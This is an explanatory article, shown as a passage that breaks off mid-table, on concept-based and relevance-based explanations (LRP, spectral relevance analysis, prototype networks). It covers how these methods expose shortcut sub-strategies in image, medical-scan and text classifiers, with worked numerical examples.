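# Concept-based explanations that reveal sub-strategies in model predictions

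## Relevance, concepts and sub-strategies: the background

A concept-based explanation attributes a machine learning model's output to features that the model computes internally, such as "red feathers" or "water". Each feature gets a score for how much it contributed. Researchers who compare these scores across thousands of predictions often find that a model reaches the same answer in several ways, called sub-strategies. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays may recognize an enlarged heart by its size in one image and by a pacemaker in another. Some sub-strategies are sound, but others work only as long as new images resemble the training images, and the usual test scores don't distinguish between the two.

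The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which examined a Fisher vector classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. The classifier identified some horse pictures from the horse and its rider, and others from a source tag in a lower corner, which appears on about a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures. When the researchers cut the tag out of one such picture, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, its answer changed from car to horse. Fisher vector models are an older technique based on statistics of local image features, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

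The benchmark score did not reveal the classifier's reliance on the tag. The classifier reached an average precision of 80.45 percent for horses on the test images, which was not significantly different from the 81.60 percent reached by a neural network that ignored the tag. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the tag was useful in both. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates the general problem with a toy task, telling stars from moons. A model could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) or location, if stars and moons happen to sit in different places. All of these rules pass any test drawn in the same way as the training data. Only a test that breaks the pattern, for example by randomizing the sizes, can distinguish these rules.

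Splitting the test images into groups helps, up to a point. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks to recognize a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain. The area under the curve (AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.81 on a mixed test set. It rose to 0.85 when all the collapsed lungs had drains and fell to 0.77 when none did. The networks were best at finding patients who had already been treated, so they are less useful than one would expect from an AUC of 0.81.

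But someone first had to suspect that the drains mattered and label them. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that a gap between groups is only a hint, because the groups may differ in other ways too. A small gap is not very reassuring either. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers built on MedCLIP, a medical image-and-text model, and measured 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. They then checked some of the images labeled "no drain" and found drains in three.

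An *artifact* is a feature in the data, such as the source tag or the drain, that occurs with a label but isn't a valid reason for it. A *bias* is a model's reliance on an artifact, also called a "shortcut" or "Clever Hans behavior", after a horse that people around 1900 believed could count. Samek and Müller (2019) recount in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that Hans got about 90 percent of his answers right by reading the questioner's reaction.

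*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified formal definition of a shortcut. Some define it by its failure when the data change, others by its lack of a causal link to the label. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) distinguish artifacts with a clear place in the image, such as rulers and band-aids, from diffuse ones, such as a slight shift in brightness. Some artifacts have a medical meaning. Pacemakers, for example, are more common in X-rays of enlarged hearts, though radiologists judge the condition by the width of the heart relative to the chest.

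An artifact in the data does not guarantee a bias in the model, so one has to examine both. The experiments in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) paired target sounds with irrelevant background sounds. For four of five target classes, models trained with the background sound had higher recall on test data that contained it than models trained without it. There was no evidence of shortcut learning for dogs paired with a clock.

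### Activations and relevance scores

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's *activation*, which measures how strongly it responds to this input. In networks for images, neurons usually form *channels*. A channel applies one small filter, with the same weights, at every position of the image, which produces a map of where a certain pattern occurs. Researchers often reduce each map to its sum or maximum, so a layer with 512 channels yields 512 numbers per image.

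Activations show only what a network has responded to, while *attribution* shows how those responses contributed to the output. An attribution method takes one output, such as the score for "enlarged heart", and divides it among the pixels, neurons or channels. Each one's share is its *relevance score*. Pixel scores form a heatmap of the image, while scores for channels in a middle layer indicate which internal features mattered.

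Much of the work on sub-strategies uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). As *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes it, the method first runs the network forward to obtain all activations. It then runs backward from the output score, which it redistributes one layer at a time until it reaches the input. There are several rules for the redistribution. The basic one is the epsilon rule, which Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, write as

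$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_k z_{kj}\right)} \, R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = a_i \, w_{ij}$$

Here *R<sub>j</sub>* is the relevance that neuron *j* in the upper layer has received, and *R<sub>i</sub>* is the relevance that neuron *i* in the layer below receives. The contribution *z<sub>ij</sub>* is the activation of neuron *i* times the weight of its connection to *j*. The rule distributes each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The small number ε keeps the denominator from getting too close to zero when the contributions nearly cancel.

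Suppose the output neuron for "enlarged heart" has only three inputs, and people have named the channels behind them by looking at examples.

| Input channel | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Relevance, ε near 0 | Relevance, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart outline | 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Pacemaker | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Ribs | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sum | | | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

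The output, 4.0, is also the relevance to be distributed. With a negligible ε, the heart outline gets 2.5/4.0 of it, which is 2.5, and the three scores add up to the output again. This is the conservation property of LRP. Relevance and contribution are equal for an output neuron, but they can differ in lower layers. If the same neuron were in a middle layer and received a relevance of only 2.0 from above, its inputs would get 1.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

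In the last column, with an exaggerated ε of 1, the stabilizer removes a fifth of the relevance. The proportion lost is largest at neurons whose inputs add up to a small total. A larger ε therefore leaves relevance mainly with the stronger connections, an effect that *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) also describes. Because of this loss, relevance is only approximately conserved in practice. Scores can be negative when an input counts against the output.

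The ribs channel is by far the most active of the three, at 10, but has the least relevance because its weight to "enlarged heart" is close to zero. If the network had a second output for "rib fracture", with a weight of 0.8 from the same channel, the channel's relevance for that output would be 8, while its activation would still be 10. Unlike activation, relevance is always specific to an output.

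Real networks show the same thing. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) studied four filters of an image network that all respond to buttons and keys. All four were active on a picture of a remote control, so they would look like duplicates if judged by activation alone, but their relevance differed. Two filters for round buttons had positive relevance for "remote control", a filter for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and filter 446 had none, though it was highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed.

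Heydari and colleagues measured the difference on a small scale, in two networks that analyze drone images of floods. They switched off channels one by one, starting with those that each method ranked highest, and recorded how the output changed. Ranking by activation did only slightly better than a random order. Ranking by LRP relevance did clearly better, but so did simpler scores based on gradients, so the result supports attribution in general more than LRP in particular.

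### How a network represents a concept

Channels in a real network don't come with names like those in the table. In this literature, a *concept* is a feature that the model computes internally and that people try to name by looking at examples, typically the images for which it was most active or most relevant. The name is a guess and can be wrong or too narrow.

A layer with *n* neurons produces *n* numbers for each image, which are the coordinates of a point in an *n*-dimensional activation space. A concept can be represented in this space in several ways. The simplest assumption is that each *neuron* or channel, which corresponds to one axis, stands for one concept. A concept may also be a *direction*, a weighted mixture of many neurons, which researchers call a concept activation vector (CAV). Or it may be a *subspace*, such as the plane that two directions span, which lets the concept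 vary in more than one way.

Single neurons are convenient because their values can be read directly, with no information lost in converting them to another representation. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) chose them for this reason in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, while noting that nobody yet knows which representation is easiest for people to interpret. Pahde and colleagues name two weaknesses of single neurons. Several neurons may represent the same concept (*redundancy*), and one neuron may respond to several concepts that seem unrelated (*polysemanticity*).

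Achtibat and colleagues examined an image of a safe with a watermark across the middle. At least six filters in the same layer were relevant there, all responding to white strokes, so switching off any one would have left the others active. One of the six, filter 361, also helped the network recognize pumas by their whiskers and spider webs by their threads. Whether that makes it polysemantic depends on how one describes it. "Thin pale lines" is arguably a single visual feature, but the difference between a whisker and a watermark matters to someone who wants to remove the watermark bias, because deleting the filter would also damage the recognition of pumas.

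Directions can handle both problems. Suppose that two neurons each respond partly to rulers in photographs of skin, and that the ruler direction gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.8. An image with activations of 3 and 4 then scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. An image with activations of 5 and 0 scores only 3. It has the highest single activation, but that may have come from something else that the first neuron responds to. A more basic reason to expect concepts to correspond to directions is that a network probably has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. Many researchers therefore assume that it stores concepts as overlapping mixtures, an arrangement known as *superposition*. The right directions are hard to find, whether from labeled examples or by methods that discover concepts without labels.

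### What counts as a sub-strategy

Once a layer has a set of concepts, every prediction has a *concept relevance vector*, which lists each concept's relevance score for that output. In the invented example it was (2.5, 1.0, 0.5) for heart outline, pacemaker and ribs. Another X-ray might give (0.2, 3.5, 0.3). Both lists add up to 4.0, so the network gives both patients the same score for an enlarged heart, but in the second case nearly all of the evidence comes from the pacemaker.

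If many X-rays give lists like the first and many others give lists like the second, the model has two sub-strategies for this class. A *sub-strategy* is a recurring pattern of concept use that leads a model to predict a given class for some of its inputs, so a single unusual image does not count as one. Researchers look for these patterns by grouping heatmaps or concept relevance vectors, and some then represent each group by a typical case, called a prototype.

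Most sub-strategies are harmless. Dreyer and colleagues expected several per class because, for example, people photograph flamingos from different distances and angles. Heydari and colleagues sorted a network's car detections into white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and a leftover group of blurry vehicles, which made up 11 percent of the training examples. They describe these as four strategies that the network had developed, but they had set the number of groups to four themselves. The number of sub-strategies a model has depends partly on how finely one divides its predictions. Pahde and colleagues caution that a rare pattern can be clinically valid reasoning that the model seldom needs. It usually takes an expert to distinguish such reasoning from a flaw.

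The word "strategy" is a figure of speech. Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors on the training data. If a source tag helps to reduce them, the weights come to depend on the tag. This process doesn't require the model to plan, prefer an easier solution or be aware that the tag is irrelevant to the task.

Using different strategies for different inputs is easily confused with combining several kinds of evidence in one prediction. Almost every prediction mixes evidence, and Achtibat and colleagues describe an ordinary heatmap as many internal processes superimposed. For their image of a safe, they switched off the 20 most relevant filters in the area of the watermark, one after another. The network's confidence fell, but the watermark was not decisive for the correct answer, so valid and invalid evidence had both contributed to the prediction. By contrast, the classifier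 could no longer recognize the horse picture without its tag, so that decision depended on the invalid evidence.

Averaging relevance over many images can hide whether a model uses the same features for every image or different features for different images. Lapuschkin and colleagues give the example of a network that recognized some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, while the average heatmap only highlighted the center of the image. The same can happen with concepts. Suppose that in two X-ray models, the heart outline and the pacemaker each have an average relevance of 2 for "enlarged heart". In the first model, both concepts have a relevance of 2 in every X-ray. In the second, half of the X-rays get 4 from the heart outline and nothing from the pacemaker, and the other half get the reverse. Removing the pacemaker channel halves the first model's score for every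 X-ray, but it leaves the second model's score unchanged for half of the X-rays and reduces it to zero for the rest.

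## Grouping heatmaps to find prediction strategies, 2019 to 2022

A heatmap explains a single prediction. To learn how a classifier recognizes horses in general, someone would have to look at hundreds of heatmaps, since an average heatmap can hide separate strategies. People reading heatmaps by eye also tend to look for what they expect. Lapuschkin and colleagues checked heatmaps for all 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC by hand and missed an artifact at the edges of airplane pictures. They found it only with *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), a partly automated method they introduced in 2019.

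SpRAy sorts the heatmaps of one class into groups of similar heatmaps, so a person only has to look at a few examples from each group. It groups heatmaps rather than photographs because a source tag covers very few pixels and hardly affects how similar two photographs are. When the researchers grouped the horse photographs directly, the groups reflected scenery and color. A heatmap highlights the tag if the classifier relied on it and leaves dark whatever the classifier ignored.

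### From heatmaps to groups

The method first computes an LRP heatmap for every image of a class, then shrinks the heatmaps to a common format because the images differ in size and shape. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a 20 by 20 grid over each heatmap and added up the relevance in each cell, which gave 400 numbers per image. Grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 cells led to much the same results.

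The third step builds a graph in which every heatmap is a node. For each heatmap, the method finds the *k* others whose numbers are closest to its own. It links two heatmaps if either is among the other's nearest neighbors:

$$w_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \text{ is among the } k \text{ nearest neighbors of } j \text{, or } j \text{ among those of } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

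The researchers set *k* to the logarithm of the number of images. In a small invented example, six horse pictures all have an output of 12, and only two cells of the grid ever have any relevance: one in the center, where the horse is, and one in the corner, where some pictures have a source tag. With *k* = 2, the neighbors are as follows (the last column is used below).

| Heatmap | Relevance in center | Relevance in corner | Two nearest neighbors | Entry in second eigenvector |
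|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 2, 3 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 1, 3 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 2, 1 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 5, 3 | −0.26 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 4, 6 | −0.46 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 5, 4 | −0.46 |

Heatmap 3 is a neighbor of heatmap 4, which is enough to link them even though heatmap 4 is not a neighbor of heatmap 3. The graph therefore consists of two triangles, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), joined by a single link between 3 and 4.

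A person can see the two groups at a glance, but not in a graph with hundreds of nodes. The fourth step therefore uses the *graph Laplacian*, *L* = *D* − *W*. Here *W* is the matrix of all the links *w<sub>ij</sub>*, and *D* is a diagonal matrix with each node's number of links, *d<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w<sub>ij</sub>*. For the six heatmaps,

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & 3 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 3 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & -1 & -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

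To see why this matrix is useful, give each heatmap *i* some number *y<sub>i</sub>*. Then

$$y^\top L \, y = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij} \, (y_i - y_j)^2$$

which is small when linked heatmaps have similar numbers. The eigenvalues of *L* are the values of this sum for its eigenvectors, scaled so that the squares of their entries add up to 1. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because all the differences vanish if every heatmap gets the same number. The second eigenvalue is the smallest possible sum if the numbers also have to add up to zero. Some heatmaps must then get positive numbers and others negative ones, and the sum stays low if the sign changes where there are few links.

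The eigenvalues in the example are 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The second eigenvector is positive for the first three heatmaps and negative for the others (last column of the table). The link between heatmaps 3 and 4 alone accounts for 0.27 of the 0.44. Without it, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, because the number of zeros always equals the number of unconnected groups. If all six heatmaps were linked to each other, the eigenvalues would be one zero and five sixes, a sign of a single group.

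Real heatmaps rarely form completely separate groups, so one looks for an *eigengap*, a large difference |λ<sub>i+1</sub> − λ<sub>i</sub>| between successive eigenvalues. In the example, the gap comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the normalized matrix *L*<sub>sym</sub> = *D*<sup>−1/2</sup> *L* *D*<sup>−1/2</sup>, which makes the eigenvalues comparable between classes with different numbers of images.

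A standard clustering algorithm, such as k-means, then groups the heatmaps by their entries in the eigenvectors. An optional last step uses t-SNE to plot all the heatmaps as points on a plane, with similar ones close together, so that people can browse the groups.

A model may use several strategies even when there is no clear eigengap. The researchers illustrated this with artificial data from four bell-shaped distributions whose centers were 2 units apart. At a standard deviation of 0.2, the four smallest eigenvalues were exactly zero. At 0.4, the gap after the fourth eigenvalue was still clear. At 0.8, the four distributions overlapped so much that there was no clear gap.

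### Horses, boats and airplanes

Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy separately on each of the 20 classes, for both the Fisher vector classifier and the neural network they compared it with. For horses, the eigenvalues for the Fisher vector heatmaps had clear gaps after the third and fourth. The researchers identified four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, another on wooden hurdles and other objects typical of riding competitions, and two on the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. For the neural network, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, so its heatmaps formed a single group.

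Pasting the tag onto a sports car had shown that the tag could determine the answer for individual pictures. To measure its effect on the whole class, the researchers split the horse pictures in the test set into those with a tag and those without. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the pictures with a tag, while the neural network did about equally well on both groups.

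They made the same comparison for hurdles, and this time both models did better on images with the feature. The network's heatmaps, however, showed relevance on the horses and the riders' knees, and none on the hurdles. Photographers had often caught the horses from the front in mid-jump, so pictures with hurdles also tended to show horses in a distinctive pose. A difference in performance between groups of images can therefore point to the wrong feature, and the heatmaps helped to show what the network used instead.

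The two models' scores differed most on classes such as "bird", "dog" and "sheep" and were fairly similar on the classes where SpRAy revealed odd strategies, so comparing scores class by class would also have drawn attention to other classes. For "boat", the average precision was 70.88 percent for the Fisher vector classifier and 77.20 percent for the network. But the Fisher vector classifier recognized boats by the water around and below them, and the boats themselves counted as evidence against the class because they covered up the water. When given a picture of a shipwreck on land, the classifier labeled it "aeroplane".

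The neural network also had a flaw. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had several large gaps, and one small group of heatmaps had most of its relevance along the top and bottom edges. The cause was how the researchers had padded the images. The network only accepts squares, so they had scaled each picture to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the rest of the square by repeating the border pixels. For an airplane in the sky, this produces smooth blue bands.

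To check whether the bands mattered, the researchers prepared the pictures in five other ways. On average, every alternative lowered the score for "aeroplane". Filling the edges with random noise lowered it the most, and a uniform sky blue lowered it less than random colors or cropping did. In pictures without airplanes, plain bands of a suitable color raised the score, more so in wide pictures, which get bands at the top and bottom, than in upright ones, which get them at the sides. This is good evidence that the network used the bands, since the researchers changed the input and observed the output. The network still relied mainly on the airplanes themselves, with the bands as supporting evidence.

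The method also works on a sequence of decisions. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to 931 moments from a game of Breakout, in which a neural network used a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The heatmaps fell into two or three groups that matched phases of the game. The largest covered the early phase, when the wall was mostly intact, and another covered the end, after the network had dug a tunnel and got the ball above the wall. Grouping the raw video frames instead gave many small clusters, because the picture keeps changing as bricks disappear.

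### From twenty classes to a thousand

People can compare the eigenvalues of 20 classes by eye, but ImageNet, the standard collection for training image networks, has 1,000 classes and more than a million pictures. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore added a score that ranks classes by how clearly their heatmaps separate into groups. People can then start with the most suspicious classes.

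The score relies on Fisher discriminant analysis, a technique from statistics. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the entries of heatmap *i* in the first few eigenvectors, *μ<sub>k</sub>* the mean of cluster *k* and *μ* the mean of all heatmaps. For a clustering with *K* clusters, the scatter within and between the clusters is

$$S^{(w)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{x_i \in c_k} (x_i - \mu_k)(x_i - \mu_k)^\top, \qquad S^{(b)} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\mu_k - \mu)(\mu_k - \mu)^\top$$

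The analysis looks for directions in which the scatter between clusters is as large as possible relative to the scatter within them. In the example with six heatmaps, if one uses only the second eigenvector, the scatter is 0.315 between the two clusters and 0.055 within them, a ratio of about 5.7. Because nobody knows the right number of clusters in advance, Anders and colleagues computed such a separability score *R* for a whole set 𝕂 of clusterings and took the average:

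$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|} \sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

They first tested the score on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where they could plant an artifact. They made ten versions of the data, each with 20 percent of the examples of one digit colored and everything else left white, and trained a small network on each version. To see whether a network had learned the color, they colored all the digits in the validation set. Accuracy fell from 98 to 99 percent on clean digits to below 30 percent for the networks for digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, and all five had a high *τ*.

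The score was misleading for other networks. The network for the digit 1 also had a high *τ*, although the color confused it relatively little. The network for the digit 8 often mistook colored digits for an 8, but its *τ* was close to zero, so SpRAy did not reveal the problem.

Anders and colleagues then applied the score to VGG16, a widely used image network, and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. "Laptop" scored highest because of a large cluster of pictures showing the same computer-generated laptop from the same angle on a white background, with only the pattern on the lid changing. "Garbage truck" had a cluster of pictures with the same watermark, and "stole" had a cluster of mannequins with high relevance on their heads. "Carton" had two artifacts, Chinese characters across the middle and a watermark in Latin letters at the bottom right. The watermark also appears in many other classes.

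The researchers checked the ranking by inspecting the 20 classes with the highest *τ*, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones for likely artifacts. Among the top 20, a higher *τ* was a strong indicator of an artifact, so a high score is a good reason to inspect a class. In the other two samples, *τ* was little better than chance, and some classes at the very bottom of the ranking had artifacts too, so a low score does not rule one out. The check was fairly subjective because it relied on the researchers' own judgment of what belongs in a class.

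A distinct cluster does not prove that the artifact has much influence. When Anders and colleagues added the watermark from the "garbage truck" class to all validation pictures, accuracy hardly changed, which surprised them. Adding the pattern of cut lines from the "jigsaw puzzle" class made accuracy collapse. They ran these tests as part of their work on Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a group of methods for removing such biases from a model.

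Searching a network's activations for outliers may be simpler than computing relevance scores, but it can miss artifacts. Anders and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. When they put a small gray patch into a quarter of the airplane pictures, the method found the affected pictures hardly better than chance. When they put the patch into pictures of other things and labeled these "airplane", the method found them perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0, because a mislabeled frog differs from the airplanes in more than the patch. They did not run SpRAy on the same pictures, so the experiment does not show whether SpRAy would have caught the artifact that this method missed.

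### Artifacts that move or cover the whole image

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so its groupings depend on where objects appear in the picture. Suppose three heatmaps each have 12 units of relevance, all in one cell. That cell is on a tag in the left corner in the first heatmap, on the same tag in the right corner in the second, and on a horse in the center in the third. Any two heatmaps differ by 12 in two cells, so the distance between them is √(12² + 12²), or about 17. The two tag heatmaps are therefore no closer to each other than to the horse heatmap. If a tag can appear anywhere, its heatmaps scatter and may not form a group.

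The horse tag was a relatively easy case because it was always at the bottom of the picture, usually on the left. Even so, SpRAy split it into two groups, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, probably because shrinking the heatmaps to squares put the tag in different cells.

Artifacts that cover the whole image, such as background texture or a color cast (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*), cause a different problem. They share their pixels with other features, and a heatmap has only one number for each pixel. A relevance of 5 might come entirely from an object's shape, or 2 might come from its shape and 3 from its color. In their MNIST test, Anders and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping the relevance of each pixel's red, green and blue parts separate. Researchers usually add these up for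 display, which would have discarded information about color, the one feature that mattered in this test.

A more general remedy is to group the relevance scores of an inner layer. If the network has a channel that responds to the tag, that channel's relevance summed over all positions is 12 for both pictures with a tag, wherever the tag is, and 0 for the picture without one. Color and shape may also have separate channels, even though they occupy the same pixels. Scores from deeper layers don't form a readable heatmap, so people have to look at the images in a group to work out what it means.

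Anders and colleagues tried this in several layers of VGG16. For "laptop" and "mountain bike", the groups separated best at the pixels. Both classes had simple artifacts that look much the same in every picture, such as the gray border and watermark in "mountain bike". For "swimming trunks", the groups separated best in the fourth layer. The researchers divided this class into 32 clusters and left out one at a time to see which contributed most to the score. The top two contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third consisted of men's bare chests, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not count as evidence for them. A bare chest varies much more from picture to picture than a watermark does, which may be why a deeper layer was needed to find it.

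The example also shows that the search is only partly automatic, since the most distinct cluster was harmless and a person had to recognize that the third was not. Using inner layers does not solve every problem either. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and very rare groups.

### Brain outlines and Alzheimer's disease

Before training a classifier on brain scans, researchers often use software to remove the skull and other tissue around the brain. This is known as skull-stripping and, like the padding of the airplane pictures, it changes the images before training. *Clever Hans effect in a widely used Alzheimer's disease MRI dataset* (2025) used heatmaps and SpRAy to test whether skull-stripping gives a classifier new features to exploit. The study used 990 scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of healthy people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging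 Initiative.

The researchers trained the same type of network on eight versions of these scans. Four versions showed the full head and four showed only the brain. Within each set, one version kept the original shades of gray and three were binarized, with each point turned black or white depending on its brightness. Binarizing removes the fine differences between gray and white matter, which one might expect a network's diagnosis to depend on.

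Accuracy was similar for all eight versions, and reducing the scans to pure black and white did not lower it. The brain's fine texture therefore had little influence, and the networks apparently needed little more than the brain's shape and volume.

This case is less clear-cut than the horse tag because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's size and outline are partly valid evidence. But the outline in a skull-stripped scan also depends on where the software made the cut, and accuracy alone cannot separate the effect of the disease from that of the software. A year earlier, *An unexpected confounder* (Wargnier Dauchelle, Grenier and Sdika, 2024) had raised a similar concern, showing that classifiers use brain shape on scans from several databases, even when it should not matter.

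The companion study *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the groups depend on position. It used 452 scans of a different type, whose values reflect the amount of iron in the brain. The researchers ran SpRAy first on heatmaps in the shape of each person's own brain, then on heatmaps warped to fit a standard brain. For a network trained on skull-stripped scans, the original heatmaps formed several groups that seemed to reflect the brain's outline and volume. These groups merged after warping.

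For another network, which the researchers had trained to concentrate its relevance inside the brain, the groups by contrast corresponded to patients and healthy people only after warping. The two networks had almost the same accuracy, 77.0 and 75.9 percent. Warping therefore helps when the relevant feature is a particular part of the brain, such as the iron-rich basal ganglia, but it can hide a strategy that relies on the position or size of the whole brain.

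## Networks built to decide by prototypes, from 2019

SpRAy and the attribution methods behind it explain a network after training, so someone has to check separately whether the explanation fits what the network computes. Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by building the explanation into the network. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) argued that explanations fitted afterward don't show how a network reaches its decisions. They designed a network that decides by comparing parts of an image with parts of training images, so the reasons it displays are the numbers it adds up to get its answer. People often explain difficult identifications this way. A birdwatcher may point to the head and the wing bars, and a radiologist may compare a suspected tumor with typical ones.

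The network is called ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network", and the final version of the paper appeared in 2019. A *prototypical part* is a learned feature that represents a small piece of a training image, such as a woodpecker's head.

### How ProtoPNet reaches a decision

Chen and colleagues mainly tested the network on photographs of 200 bird species. Ordinary convolutional layers first turn a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each list is a *patch feature*, *z*, which describes one region of the photograph. Every species has ten prototypical parts, *p<sub>j</sub>*, which are lists of the same length. For each part, the network measures the distance to all 49 patch features and converts the distance to the closest one into a similarity score:

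$$s_j = \max_{z} \, \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The similarity score is high when the distance is small, and the small number ε keeps it finite when the distance is zero. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities. In the first stage of training, a part has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species.

Suppose a much smaller network distinguishes two species using three prototypical parts and an ε of 0.0001, and it processes a photograph of a woodpecker.

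| Prototypical part | Smallest squared distance | Similarity | Contribution to "woodpecker" | Contribution to "sparrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker head | 0.0024 | 6.0 | 6.0 | −3.0 |
| Woodpecker wing | 0.0186 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Sparrow head | 0.58 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Score | | | 9.5 | −4.0 |

The network predicts "woodpecker", and the explanation consists of the table and pictures of the matched regions. The real network produced comparable similarity scores for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, with 6.499 for the head and 4.392 for the wing.

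Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypical parts together. It penalizes wrong answers and rewards the network when each training image has a patch close to at least one part of its own species and no patch close to the parts of other species. The second stage replaces each part with the nearest patch feature from a training image of the same species, so people can see what the part stands for by looking at the corresponding region of the photograph. The third stage adjusts the weights and pushes the negative ones toward zero, because explanations such as "it is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a woodpecker" are not very useful. In the example, setting the negative weights to exactly zero would change the scores to 10.0 and 1.0.

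Building the explanation into the network reduces accuracy only slightly. Chen and colleagues compared six versions of ProtoPNet with ordinary networks of the same type. The largest loss was 3.5 percentage points, and two versions were more accurate than the ordinary networks.

### What a list of matched parts leaves out

ProtoPNet divides a class score exactly into one contribution per prototypical part, but *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) points out that the same would hold for any network whose last step is a weighted sum. Contributions should be tested by checking whether removing a part from the image changes the output as its contribution predicts. The paper presents a newer type of network that keeps the parts of an image separate, and tests it by swapping one part for the same part from an image of another class. In collections of closely related classes, the swapped-in part pointed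 to the class it came from in 57 to 80 percent of cases and to the original image's class in at most 0.5 percent, while the contributions of the other parts hardly changed.

Even a faithful list of parts describes only one image. Suppose that ProtoPNet recognizes perched woodpeckers by the head and wing, and flying ones by the belly and tail. These would be two sub-strategies, but nothing in the network represents them. It stores the four parts without any record of which ones tend to occur together. To find the two patterns, someone would have to collect the contributions for many photographs and group them, much as SpRAy groups heatmaps. (In PCX, a later method that does group predictions, a "prototype" is a typical pattern of concept use in a whole prediction, not a part of an image.)

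### ProtoTEx and its user study

Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to text in *PROTOTEX*. Their network, ProtoTEx, decides whether a sentence from a news article contains propaganda. It compares the whole sentence with 20 prototypes, each representing a cluster of training sentences, and calculates the answer from the distances. One prototype is reserved for sentences without propaganda, which have little else in common. To explain an answer, ProtoTEx shows the training sentences closest to the most influential prototypes.

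ProtoTEx had a macro-F1 score of 0.75 (1 is perfect), the same as BART-large, the language model it is built on. At first, many of its 20 prototypes were near-duplicates. The five training sentences nearest to each prototype included only 17 different sentences in total, out of a possible 100. After the researchers normalized the distances, there were 88, and different prototypes were closest to different kinds of propaganda. The prototypes are closer to a set of sub-strategies than ProtoPNet's parts are, because each one covers a group of whole inputs. But the groups reflect how similar the sentences are inside the network, and don't show which words or features led to the decision.

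The researchers also tested whether the explanations help people predict what the model will do. They chose 20 sentences, half of which the model had classified wrongly, and collected 540 responses across this and a related task. Participants saw a sentence with five training sentences, either ProtoTEx's explanation or a random selection, and rated how likely the model was to classify the sentence as propaganda. They could also answer that they had no idea.

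| | ProtoTEx's examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
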